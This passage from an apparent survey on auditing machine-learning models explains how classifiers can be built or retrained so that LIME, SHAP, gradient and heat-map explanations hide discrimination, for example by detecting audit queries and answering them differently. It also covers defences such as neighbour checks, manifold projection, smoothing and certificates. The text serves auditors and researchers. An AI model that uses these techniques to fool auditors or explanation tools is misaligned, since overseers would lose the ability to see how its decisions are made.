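An auditor can also ask which other models the bank could have chosen. According to Rudin, software can now list every accurate small decision tree for some datasets. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) offers ways to sample good rule sets when listing them all would take too long. With such a list, a regulator could ask the bank why it refuses part-time workers when an equally accurate rule would have treated men and women alike.

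## Classifiers that behave differently on the test points of LIME and SHAP

A bank that uses a black-box model has not committed itself to a published rule, so an auditor can learn how the model behaves only from the inputs she submits. When she uses LIME or SHAP, most of these inputs are artificial. LIME adds random noise to each feature separately and SHAP combines values from different people's records, so neither respects how features depend on each other. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) that SHAP can pair the size of a large house with the price of a small one. The model's prediction for such a house affects the explanation, even though it affects no real buyer or seller.

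In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, a year before their work on counterfactuals, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used this weakness to hide extreme discrimination. The "dieselgate" in the other paper's title refers to a similar trick by Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

### A classifier in two parts

The deceptive classifier $e$ combines two others:

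$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In this attack, $f$ discriminates, while $\psi$ bases its decisions on a harmless decoy feature. A detector judges which inputs look real. Real applicants get decisions from $f$, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive outputs from $\psi$ and report that the decoy matters. An auditor can therefore get a false explanation even when using a standard method correctly with unmanipulated reference data.

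Telling artificial points from real ones isn't hard for the detector. When Slack and colleagues reduced the COMPAS data to two dimensions, the points LIME had generated lay in visibly different places from those for real defendants.

They tested the attack on three datasets, with classifiers that used only the sensitive attribute. On COMPAS, $f$ rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. On Communities and Crime it used the share of white residents, and on German Credit it used gender. The decoys were random features added to the data, except on German Credit, where the decoy was the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the sensitive attribute was no longer the top-ranked feature in the explanations of held-out cases, and how often the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as $f$.

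| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decision as $f$ (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient for the decoy from 0 to 0.42. When the attack used two decoys, they were the two top-ranked features in nearly every case.

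### Why SHAP is harder to fool

SHAP's summing rule requires the attributions to add up to the person's real prediction minus the average prediction, and the company can't change this total without changing real decisions.

Suppose there are ten features, including race and one decoy, and half of all defendants are black. The detector recognises every mixture of two people's records as artificial. The classifier rates a black defendant as high risk, which is an output of 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference, 0.5. If his decoy value also indicates high risk, SHAP attributes the whole 0.5 to the decoy and nothing to race.

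If the defendant's decoy value points to low risk, every mixture that contains it scores 0, but his complete record still scores 1. Whichever other feature completes the record therefore appears to raise the score from 0 to 1. Each feature comes last in a tenth of the orders, so race and the eight remaining features get 0.1 each, and the decoy gets −0.4. The decoy still has the largest attribution in magnitude, but it now counts against the rating he received, which might make an auditor suspicious.

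With two decoys, $\psi$ predicted high risk when exactly one of them was present. In the unfavourable case, each decoy gets only −0.15, while race gets 0.1. Race can therefore easily come first if the detector misses a few mixtures. This probably explains the lower success rates with two decoys. LIME has no summing rule, and one real record hardly affects the result among its thousands of artificial cases.

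### What the deception costs

The classifiers built against LIME made the same decision as $f$ on every held-out case. Those built against SHAP did not, because the detector misclassified some real cases as artificial, and the decoy's output was used for them. A random decoy agrees with $f$ about half the time, so the detector must have misclassified about twice as many cases as there were mismatches. On Communities and Crime, that is about half of all real communities. If these errors fell evenly on both groups, the gap between the groups' rates dropped from 100 percentage points to about 50.

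How often the attack's classifier matches $f$ varies with the setup. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) repeated the attack against SHAP with somewhat different settings in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. With one decoy, their classifiers matched $f$ on 93% of cases for COMPAS, 83% for German Credit and 97% for Communities and Crime.

SHAP still ranked race as the most important feature for 16% of the held-out COMPAS defendants, or about 100 people. Slack and colleagues therefore overstate their SHAP results when they write in their introduction that the explanations flagged the sensitive attribute as important for none of the test cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja note that a few cases with race ranked first would be enough to alert an inspector. A defendant who sees only his own explanation would probably not notice anything wrong.

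Counting decisions by group would reveal discrimination this extreme, even without a post-hoc explanation. The attack would be more useful to a company that admits to a gap between groups but claims that it comes from legitimate features, as in the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe.

The attack depends on the quality of the detector, which Slack and colleagues measured with the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed detections and false alarms. The attack failed against LIME at lower scores but abruptly began to work once the score passed about 0.8. Against SHAP, it began to work at about 0.45 but improved gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

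Changing the settings of the explanation method didn't stop the attacks. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of kernel widths, and the attack on SHAP worked equally well when the reference data had 5 or 15 typical cases instead of the 10 the researchers had assumed. Switching from LIME to SHAP did help, because classifiers built to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP. Classifiers built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

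### Checking answers against real neighbours

Carmichael and Scheirer look for answers that don't fit the model's decisions on similar real cases. The auditor first collects real cases and the model's decisions on them. For each artificial input $x$, she finds the 15 most similar real cases and computes

$$s(x) = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours that got the same decision as $x$, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the farthest that got a different one. If all 15 got the same decision as $x$, $d_{\text{other}}$ counts as infinite and the score is 1. If the model approves an artificial applicant but refused all 15 neighbours, the score is 0.

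To detect an attack, the auditor compares the scores of artificial inputs with those of real cases she has set aside. She measures the area between the two cumulative distributions, which is essentially the difference between the average scores. The ranges in the table cover attacks with one and two decoys.

| Dataset | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
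| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 catches every attack without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's inputs are so unrealistic that even an undisguised model gives odd outputs for them. These scores typically varied by about 0.01 between runs, so an auditor who fixed the LIME threshold in advance could easily get a wrong result. The models without an attack were simple discriminatory rules, and the outputs of a complicated undisguised model might vary more between neighbouring inputs and so raise more false alarms.

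An auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation. She discards artificial inputs with low scores, draws new ones until she has enough, and runs LIME or SHAP on the model's answers to the remaining inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the correlation between the resulting rankings and the features that the model really used. For SHAP on German Credit, it was 0.24 without an attack, 0.12 under attack and 0.27 after filtering. These values are low partly because the model used only one feature, so the order of the rest was arbitrary. Filtering generally restored the sensitive attribute's rank, but for LIME with one decoy on Communities and Crime, it raised the attribute's importance in second place but not in first.

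The neighbour scores worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data as with all of it. Still, realistic cases can be expensive to collect, and a company might notice a large number of queries. Carmichael and Scheirer also didn't test a company that uses the deception only some of the time, which would be harder to detect. AXE, the nearest-neighbour check from the previous section, starts from real cases instead of artificial ones, so this attack has little to exploit.

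### More realistic test points

Another defence is to make the artificial cases so realistic that the detector can't recognise them. In the house example, realistic cases would be other large houses with high prices. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) proposed this defence for LIME, using a neural network to generate plausible records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested three other generators with both LIME and SHAP. They also let the attacker train the detector with the same generators, which makes the test more demanding.

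Two of the generators made LIME considerably harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit. The best one, which learns the data with a collection of decision trees, also worked best for SHAP. On Communities and Crime, the generators didn't help LIME much. Many features in that dataset are shares of a population that must add up to 100%. The researchers suspect that the generators broke such constraints and that the detector learned to spot the violations. The third generator, a neural network, made LIME easier to fool, perhaps because the researchers had chosen its settings badly.

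Using a generator helped SHAP less than LIME, probably because SHAP still replaces only some of a person's values, so it can create an implausible mixture of two plausible records. IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values, was already fairly robust without a generator. IME fills in values from many existing records, whereas SHAP used a small set of typical cases.

The generators also changed the explanations of honest models, considerably for LIME but hardly at all for SHAP and IME. An auditor who uses the defence with LIME is therefore changing the explanation method as well. The auditor also needs data to train a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

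The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists related defences. One chooses SHAP's comparison cases from those similar to the applicant's. Another lets users state which inputs are impossible so that LIME avoids them, but Carmichael and Scheirer object that this needs expert knowledge and works only with discrete data.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

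*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value to try to combine the strengths of the two methods. LIME resists weak detectors but then fails suddenly, whereas SHAP starts to weaken earlier and declines slowly. On COMPAS, the combined method's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's.

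This is weak evidence, because the paper used detectors built against LIME or SHAP separately. It acknowledges that none was built against the combination, so the comparison isn't fair. Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values also has an obvious flaw. If an attack on LIME reduces its value for race to zero, the product is zero too, however large the SHAP value is. The paper justifies using SHAP values as a scaling factor by saying that they lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative. Two negative values give a positive product, so a reader can no longer tell whether the feature counted for or against the person.

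### Credit for a feature that the model never uses

All the sampling defences try to keep the test points realistic. The fullest version of this approach uses the conditional expectations from the first section. Researchers call the resulting Shapley values conditional. They call the usual ones, which assume independent features, interventional, because these treat a feature as something we can set without changing the others. In the example of equal features, however, conditional values gave half the credit to a feature that the model never used. The same problem arises when two features are correlated but not equal.

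Suppose a bank's score is simply income, $x_1$, and ignores rent, $x_2$. Both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.85. If we know only an applicant's rent, our best estimate of her score is $0.85x_2$. If we know her income, we know the score exactly, and learning her rent adds nothing. The conditional Shapley value averages over both orders:

$$\phi_{\text{rent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.85x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = 0.425x_2, \qquad \phi_{\text{income}} = x_1 - 0.425x_2.$$

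For an applicant whose income is 1 below average and whose rent is 2 below average, conditional Shapley values assign −0.85 to rent and −0.15 to income. She would conclude that she was refused the loan mainly because her rent was low. Interventional values assign −1 to income and 0 to rent, which matches how the bank calculated the score.

If both features follow a normal distribution, the unused feature gets the larger attribution for 32% of applicants. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, simulated this setup and found that conditional values ranked the unused feature first in more than 30% of 500 cases. They then changed the model only in regions that contain about 0.1% of the data. The test error stayed at zero, but interventional values now ranked the unused feature first in more than half of the cases.

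### Model or data

Sarpong and Commey describe a disagreement among researchers about which kind of Shapley value to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, because using conditional ones confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management, because interventional ones depend on predictions for impossible cases and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

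Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on data from the lending site LendingClub and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than following the other ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the model's output falls when that feature is set to its average. The experiment still shows why a refused applicant would want the interventional version.

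Their second example favours conditional values. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use one gene from each group of correlated genes. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and found more of the 40, which suits a biologist who wants to know which genes to study next and doesn't care which ones the model used.

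Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a case for conditional values that bears more directly on manipulation. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. The interventional value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. On this view, an explanation should describe the information a model uses rather than the column it reads, because other features can stand in for sex.

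Interventional values can fail even without manipulation. In a test on artificial data, 1% of cases were unusual because of their first five features out of 20, and a trained detector identified all of these cases correctly. Interventional values failed to rank those five features highest in between a quarter and two thirds of the cases, depending on the noise. Conditional values made far fewer mistakes, because computing interventional values involves mixing records, which creates more unusual cases.

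Conditional Shapley values can give credit to features that a model doesn't use, and this can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, and conditional values still gave credit to body mass index because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. An auditor could similarly look for proxies of race in a model that excludes race, though Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks of correlation would also work. But a non-zero value for race doesn't show that the model's developer used a proxy on purpose, or that race had any effect beyond that of legitimate features that correlate with it.

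Conditional values are also hard to compute. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that they require another model of how the features are related. If the bank builds that model, it makes another choice that can affect the explanation. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over the two versions as ongoing.

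### Between the two versions

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It mixes records as interventional SHAP does, but uses a classifier to discard unrealistic mixtures. In the simulation, it ranked the unused feature first for 4% of cases with the original model and about 10% with the altered one. Taufiq and colleagues also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets, using decoy features that correlated with race. Interventional and conditional SHAP values both ranked a decoy first more often than race, the conditional values because of the correlation. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most cases and never ranked a decoy first.

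The auditor has to decide which inputs count as realistic. A narrower definition leaves fewer inputs on which the model can behave deceptively, but it makes the attributions depend more on correlations between features. If the definition includes inputs that the company's detector recognises as artificial, the company can still use them to manipulate the explanation.

An auditor can also compute both versions. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits an attribution into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from dependencies between features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both versions in an audit of income predictions. In the rent example, a report with both would give rent 0 and −0.85, so the applicant could see that the −0.85 came from the correlation. But with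 a two-part classifier, the 0 could be false, because the interventional version still relies on the model's outputs for people who don't exist.

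## Image and credit models whose gradients were changed but not their predictions

LIME and SHAP can be manipulated because they run the model on artificial cases. A provider can also exploit the input gradient, even though it depends only on how the model behaves right around the real case, because even a tiny change can move a case off the data manifold. For example, if two features always have equal values, changing only one of them, even slightly, produces a case that matches no applicant.

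For a photograph, the gradient gives a saliency map, usually drawn as a heat map of the pixels. Raw gradients make noisy heat maps, so many people use variants such as SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score back through the network, with each unit dividing its share among the units that fed it. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the patterns that a late layer has detected, which produces a coarse patch of colour over the important region.

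### Two equal features and a factor of 1,000

Suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ for every applicant and that a bank's score is simply $x_1$. The bank can replace this model with

$$g = x_1 + k\,(x_2 - x_1) = (1-k)\,x_1 + k\,x_2.$$

The bracket is zero for every applicant, so changing $k$ does not affect the predictions. But it does change the gradient, which is $(1-k,\; k)$. With $k = 1000$ the gradient is $(-999,\; 1000)$, and a reader would conclude that the first feature counts heavily against applicants.

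This gradient is correct, because an applicant whose $x_2$ exceeded her $x_1$ by 0.01 would score 10 points more, but no such applicant exists. Sarpong and Commey list a requirement called implementation invariance, under which models that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. Gradients meet this requirement, but it doesn't help here, because models with different values of $k$ compute different functions, which agree only on the line $x_1 = x_2$.

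The bank can't choose both numbers freely, because they add up to 1 for every $k$. This is because the score rises by 1 when both features rise by 1, as real applicants show. The features also have to match very closely, or the model's error grows. In the earlier example of salary and deposits, which typically differ by 0.1, $k = 10$ would double the model's mean squared error from 1 to 2, and $k = 1000$ would raise it to about 10,000.

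### Almost any explanation for the same predictions

Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that the inputs have $D$ features, that all real cases lie on a smooth surface $S$ with only $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$, and that the derivatives of the model $g$ are bounded. Then for any target explanation $h^t$ there is another model $\tilde g$, with gradient $\tilde h$, such that for every $x$ in $S$

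$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\tilde h_i(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \leq \frac{d}{D}.$$

The paper first rescales the explanations so that every value lies between −0.5 and 0.5, since only their relative sizes matter. It also proves versions of its result for gradient × input and for one form of LRP.

For the proof, we choose axes so that the first $d$ run along the surface. The predictions on real cases determine the slopes in these directions, but Anders and colleagues show that a smooth function can have any slopes in the remaining $D - d$ directions. So only the first $d$ components can differ from the target, and each adds at most 1 to the sum.

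For images of 28 × 28 pixels, $D$ is 784, and Anders and colleagues approximate the surface with 30 dimensions, which gives a bound of about 0.04. For the two equal features, the bound is 1/2, so the theorem guarantees little. The ratio can also understate an attacker's error, because the proof measures errors along the chosen axes and not pixel by pixel. A target that points mostly along the surface is harder to match.

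### A sexist credit model and the number 42

Their credit example has two features, gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It also adds $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score. This term is always zero, so no decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender's share of the total absolute weight falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

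This is more an illustration than an experiment. Anders and colleagues generated the applicants artificially because the licences of the two real datasets they had used did not allow publication. The manipulation is also crude. Every man scores at least 0.9 and every woman at most −0.8, so counting approvals by sex would expose the model, and an auditor might wonder why paying taxes counts so heavily against applicants.

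For neural networks, nobody can write down the altered model directly, so Anders and colleagues retrained existing networks, penalising any change in the outputs and any difference between the network's heat map and a target, a picture of the number 42. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). On images the networks had not seen, the heat maps showed the 42, and their structural similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single network could fool three explanation methods, namely gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

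The paper reports that accuracy changed by about 0.2%. That matches the results on the digit and clothing images, but on CIFAR10 accuracy fell from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%. The theorem guarantees identical predictions, but retraining only approximates this.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues defend against this manipulation by projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary, which discards the part that real cases don't determine. In the example of two equal features, the only such direction is (1, 1), and the projection of $(1-k,\; k)$ onto it is (0.5, 0.5) for every $k$. The bank can therefore no longer manipulate the result. However, an honest model that uses only $x_1$ also gets (0.5, 0.5), so the result no longer shows which feature the model uses. Conditional Shapley values have the same drawback, for the same reason.

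In the credit example, the defence works much better. Both the original and the manipulated model get 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. The projection splits income's weight between income and taxes, although the original model never used taxes. Gender keeps its full weight because it varies independently of the other two. The projection is therefore most useful when the sensitive attribute has no close proxy. If another feature duplicated gender exactly, gender would get only half the weight.

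Anders and colleagues also had to estimate the directions in which the data vary. For the digits and clothing, they fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours. CIFAR10 has too few similar photographs for this, so they trained networks to compress and reconstruct the images, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger collections such as ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

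When networks were trained to manipulate the projected heat maps directly, the results resembled the target much less. This makes sense because changing the slopes along the manifold also changes the predictions, so an attacker can exploit only errors in the estimated directions. The result also depends on how many directions the auditor keeps. Deposits differ slightly from salary, so an auditor who keeps both directions leaves the manipulated gradient unchanged.

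### Retrained models and the accuracy they lose

A year earlier, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had shown in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that retraining can make heat maps misleading, though they did not provide the theory. They took three standard networks for ImageNet and added a penalty on the heat map to the usual training objective. Some versions of the penalty moved the highlighted area to the edges of the picture or away from the pixels that had mattered most. Others exchanged the heat maps of two objects, so that the explanation for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine.

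By the researchers' own thresholds, the attacks that moved the highlighted area succeeded on more than half of 10,000 test images, except for one combination of network and explanation method, where the rate was 27%. The swap worked on about 95% of test images for one network and almost never for another. A network trained to fool one explanation method often fooled others too, but one that fooled LRP on 87.5% of images fooled Grad-CAM on only 0.8%.

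Heo and colleagues tested whether the manipulated networks now relied on the frame by disturbing pixels in order of importance and measuring how fast the predictions deteriorated. Disturbing the pixels that the original heat map marked as important harmed the manipulated network's predictions about as much as the original network's. Disturbing the pixels marked by the new heat map did less harm than disturbing random ones. An auditor could use this test to catch such a heat map, but disturbed images are off-manifold, so a provider who expects the test can train the network to respond differently to them.

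In *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues applied the idea to tables of personal data. They retrained small networks with a penalty on the gradient with respect to one sensitive feature, which lowered that feature's rank in six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Before retraining, SHAP ranked gender among the top five features for about 3,800 people in the Adult Income training data. After retraining, it did so for almost nobody.

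One possible reason is that gradients miss a feature wherever the function is flat, as mentioned in the first section. Suppose gender $s$ is 0 or 1 and adds $3s^2 - 2s^3$ to the score. The slope is zero at both values, but the score rises by 1 between them. This can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP swaps one person's gender for another's and should detect the difference. Part of the fall in rank may be genuine, with the network relying on proxies such as "husband" and "wife" instead. Dimanov and colleagues found that the retrained models were less fair for some features and fairer for others, so an auditor could learn little about fairness from a low rank.

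| Study | Model or data | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anders and colleagues | MNIST | 0.0 to 0.1 |
| | FashionMNIST | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| | CIFAR10 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Heo and colleagues | VGG19 on ImageNet | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| | ResNet50 on ImageNet | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| | DenseNet121 on ImageNet | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| Dimanov and colleagues | Adult Income | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| | Bank marketing | 2.2 to 2.3 |
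| | COMPAS | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| | German Credit | 4.2 to 5.8 |

The retrained networks in the study by Dimanov and colleagues lost little accuracy, but they changed 7% to 19% of their predictions on test data. Many of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because some wrong predictions became right. An auditor who had kept the original network's decisions would notice the difference, so this is a weaker form of manipulation than the one in the theorem, which leaves every real decision unchanged.

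### Changing the picture instead of the model

An attacker who can't change the model may still be able to change its input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs that pushed the heat map towards a target while keeping the network's output almost constant. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the heat map of a cat. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and the network's classification never changed.

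Retraining the model suits a dishonest bank, because the bank controls the model and retraining affects every explanation at once. Altering the input requires access to each case, and an auditor who has the original photograph can generate the explanation from that instead.

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the weakness to curvature. All images that get the same score as a given photograph form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. If the contour bends sharply, a short step along it keeps the score constant but turns the gradient by a large angle. A step of 0.1 turns the gradient by about 0.6 degrees on a circular contour with a radius of 10, and by about 57 degrees on one with a radius of 0.1.

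Most of the networks they studied consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. This creates a kink at zero, where the curvature is unlimited. The softplus function is a smooth substitute:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

A large $\beta$ gives almost the same kink, and a small one gives a gentle bend. For a softplus network whose gradient doesn't shrink to zero near the photograph $p$, they prove that

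$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \leq |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \leq \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0).$$

$h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $p_0$ is an altered photograph with the same score as the original, $d$ is the distance between the two along the contour, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby. $C$ depends on the network's weights. Halving $\beta$ halves the upper limit on how much the explanation can change.

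They propose replacing the ReLUs with softplus units, with $\beta$ around 1, when computing the explanation, and leaving the network that makes the predictions unchanged. This recovered the original heat maps from manipulated photographs. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were much less successful than attacks on ordinary ones. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. The drawback of the softplus method is that it explains a smoothed copy of the network rather than the original, and their plots show that the gradient's heat map changes in character as $\beta$ falls.

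Smoothing does not help with the two equal features, because that model is linear and its gradient is (−999, 1000) everywhere, with or without noise. For image networks, smoothing did make manipulation harder. To mislead SmoothGrad convincingly, Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses).

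### Certificates and what they guarantee

Later researchers have tried to build smoothness into the model itself, in which case the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that stacking many softplus layers makes a network less stable around zero, and proposes a corrected version. The network learns this version's $\beta$ during training, with a penalty on large values.

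Others have replaced average robustness with a guarantee for each case. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels in a heat map as important and the rest as unimportant, then repeat this for 100 copies of the image with random noise. If a pixel falls on the same side with a probability above 75%, they certify it. Otherwise they abstain. The certificate guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that a certified pixel keeps its status in the smoothed map under any change to the image smaller than

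$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ is the 75% threshold and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

This radius limits the combined change to all the pixels in the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a change spread evenly over them could alter each by only about 0.00026. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a fifteenth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Even at this radius, Anani and colleagues could certify almost no pixels for the gradient and most related methods when they computed them at the input. LRP did better, and so did RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

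A stable heat map can still be uninformative. At the network's last spatial layer, the plain gradient was among the easiest methods to certify, because it produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four pictures side by side, using that pattern to identify the right picture worked no better than chance.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise certificates for a related property, that the prediction stays the same when someone adds a few features to those the explanation selected. Earlier certificates apply to a smoothed classifier, not the original. Stronger smoothing gives a stronger guarantee but lowers accuracy, and the guarantees tend to be very conservative. Jin and colleagues instead estimate how often the prediction stays the same when features are added at random. For any model, about 740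 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. An attacker could still find the rare addition that changes the prediction.

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) addresses the opposite attack, in which someone changes a few words of a text to flip the prediction while keeping those words out of the explanation. The method applies to models that classify many random subsets of the words and take a majority vote. It scores each word in proportion to how often the subsets containing it receive the winning label. Suppose 550 of 1,000 subsets are labeled "safe" and 450 "harmful", and each word appears in 200 subsets. An attacker who changes one word can affect only the 200 subsets containing it, and must flip at least 51 of their labels to change the majority. If 90 of the 200 were labeled "harmful" before, at least 141 are afterwards. That is about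 70%, compared with about 50% for a typical word, so the altered word stands out in the explanation.

For a given number of altered words, the certificate gives a minimum number that must appear among the words the explanation lists as most important. The minimum share falls as the attacker alters more words and rises as the explanation lists more words. Wang and Jia leave provably secure attributions for general models to future work.

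All these certificates can be issued for any model, so a bank could obtain one for a model that it trained to mislead. With $k = 1000$, the second feature has the larger slope for every applicant and every noisy copy, so the method of Anani and colleagues would certify it as the more important feature at any radius.

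## Several circuits that explain the same neural network

The explanations in the earlier sections describe how a model's output depends on its input. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network uses and which of its parts implement it. But several incompatible accounts of a network's inner workings can pass the same tests, so even an auditor who has the network itself may not be able to settle how it reaches its decisions.

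A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each one computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier neurons. A circuit is a subset of the neurons and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. To test a circuit's fidelity as an explanation, researchers remove the rest of the network, either by setting its activations to zero or by replacing them with activations from another input, and check whether the output stays the same.

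Suppose the bank's network computes $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and approves anyone with a score of at least 0, and that the two features are always equal. Cutting either connection halves every score, which changes no decisions. For example, without the connection from $x_2$, an applicant with −1.2 on both features scores −0.6 instead of −1.2, and the bank still refuses her. Each connection alone is therefore a circuit with perfect fidelity, although the network uses both. A bank that is not allowed to consider $x_2$ could present the circuit that leaves it out. An auditor could expose this by removing that circuit and finding that the rest of the network still makes the same decisions.

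### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1.

Many researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR without error. They then looked for logic gates that each neuron could be computing, which meant choosing a boundary above which the neuron's activation counts as 1. In another XOR network, one neuron's activation was lowest when both inputs were 1, higher when only one was, and highest when neither was. This neuron computes "not both" if the boundary is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321. Because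 of choices like this, the 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for neurons that represent its intermediate steps. For example, an algorithm can compute XOR by working out "$A$ or $B$" and "$A$ and $B$", and returning 1 if only the first is true. To test whether a neuron represents "$A$ and $B$", we run the network on $A=1, B=0$ and store the neuron's activation, which should stand for 0. We then run the network on $A=B=1$ with the stored activation inserted. In the algorithm, setting "$A$ and $B$" to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all 16 pairs of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect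 accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

These totals overstate the disagreement. The number of readings multiplies quickly, since four neurons with two possible gates each can give 16. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so the tests can rule out few explanations. And 159 is unusually high compared with a later experiment, where networks had about ten such mappings on average. Still, some differences are substantial. In half of one circuit's 24 readings, one neuron computed "not both" and its neighbour "neither", and in the other half they swapped roles.

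Méloux and colleagues then varied the setting, using other logic gates as well as XOR.

| Change | Readings, starting from circuits | Mappings, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
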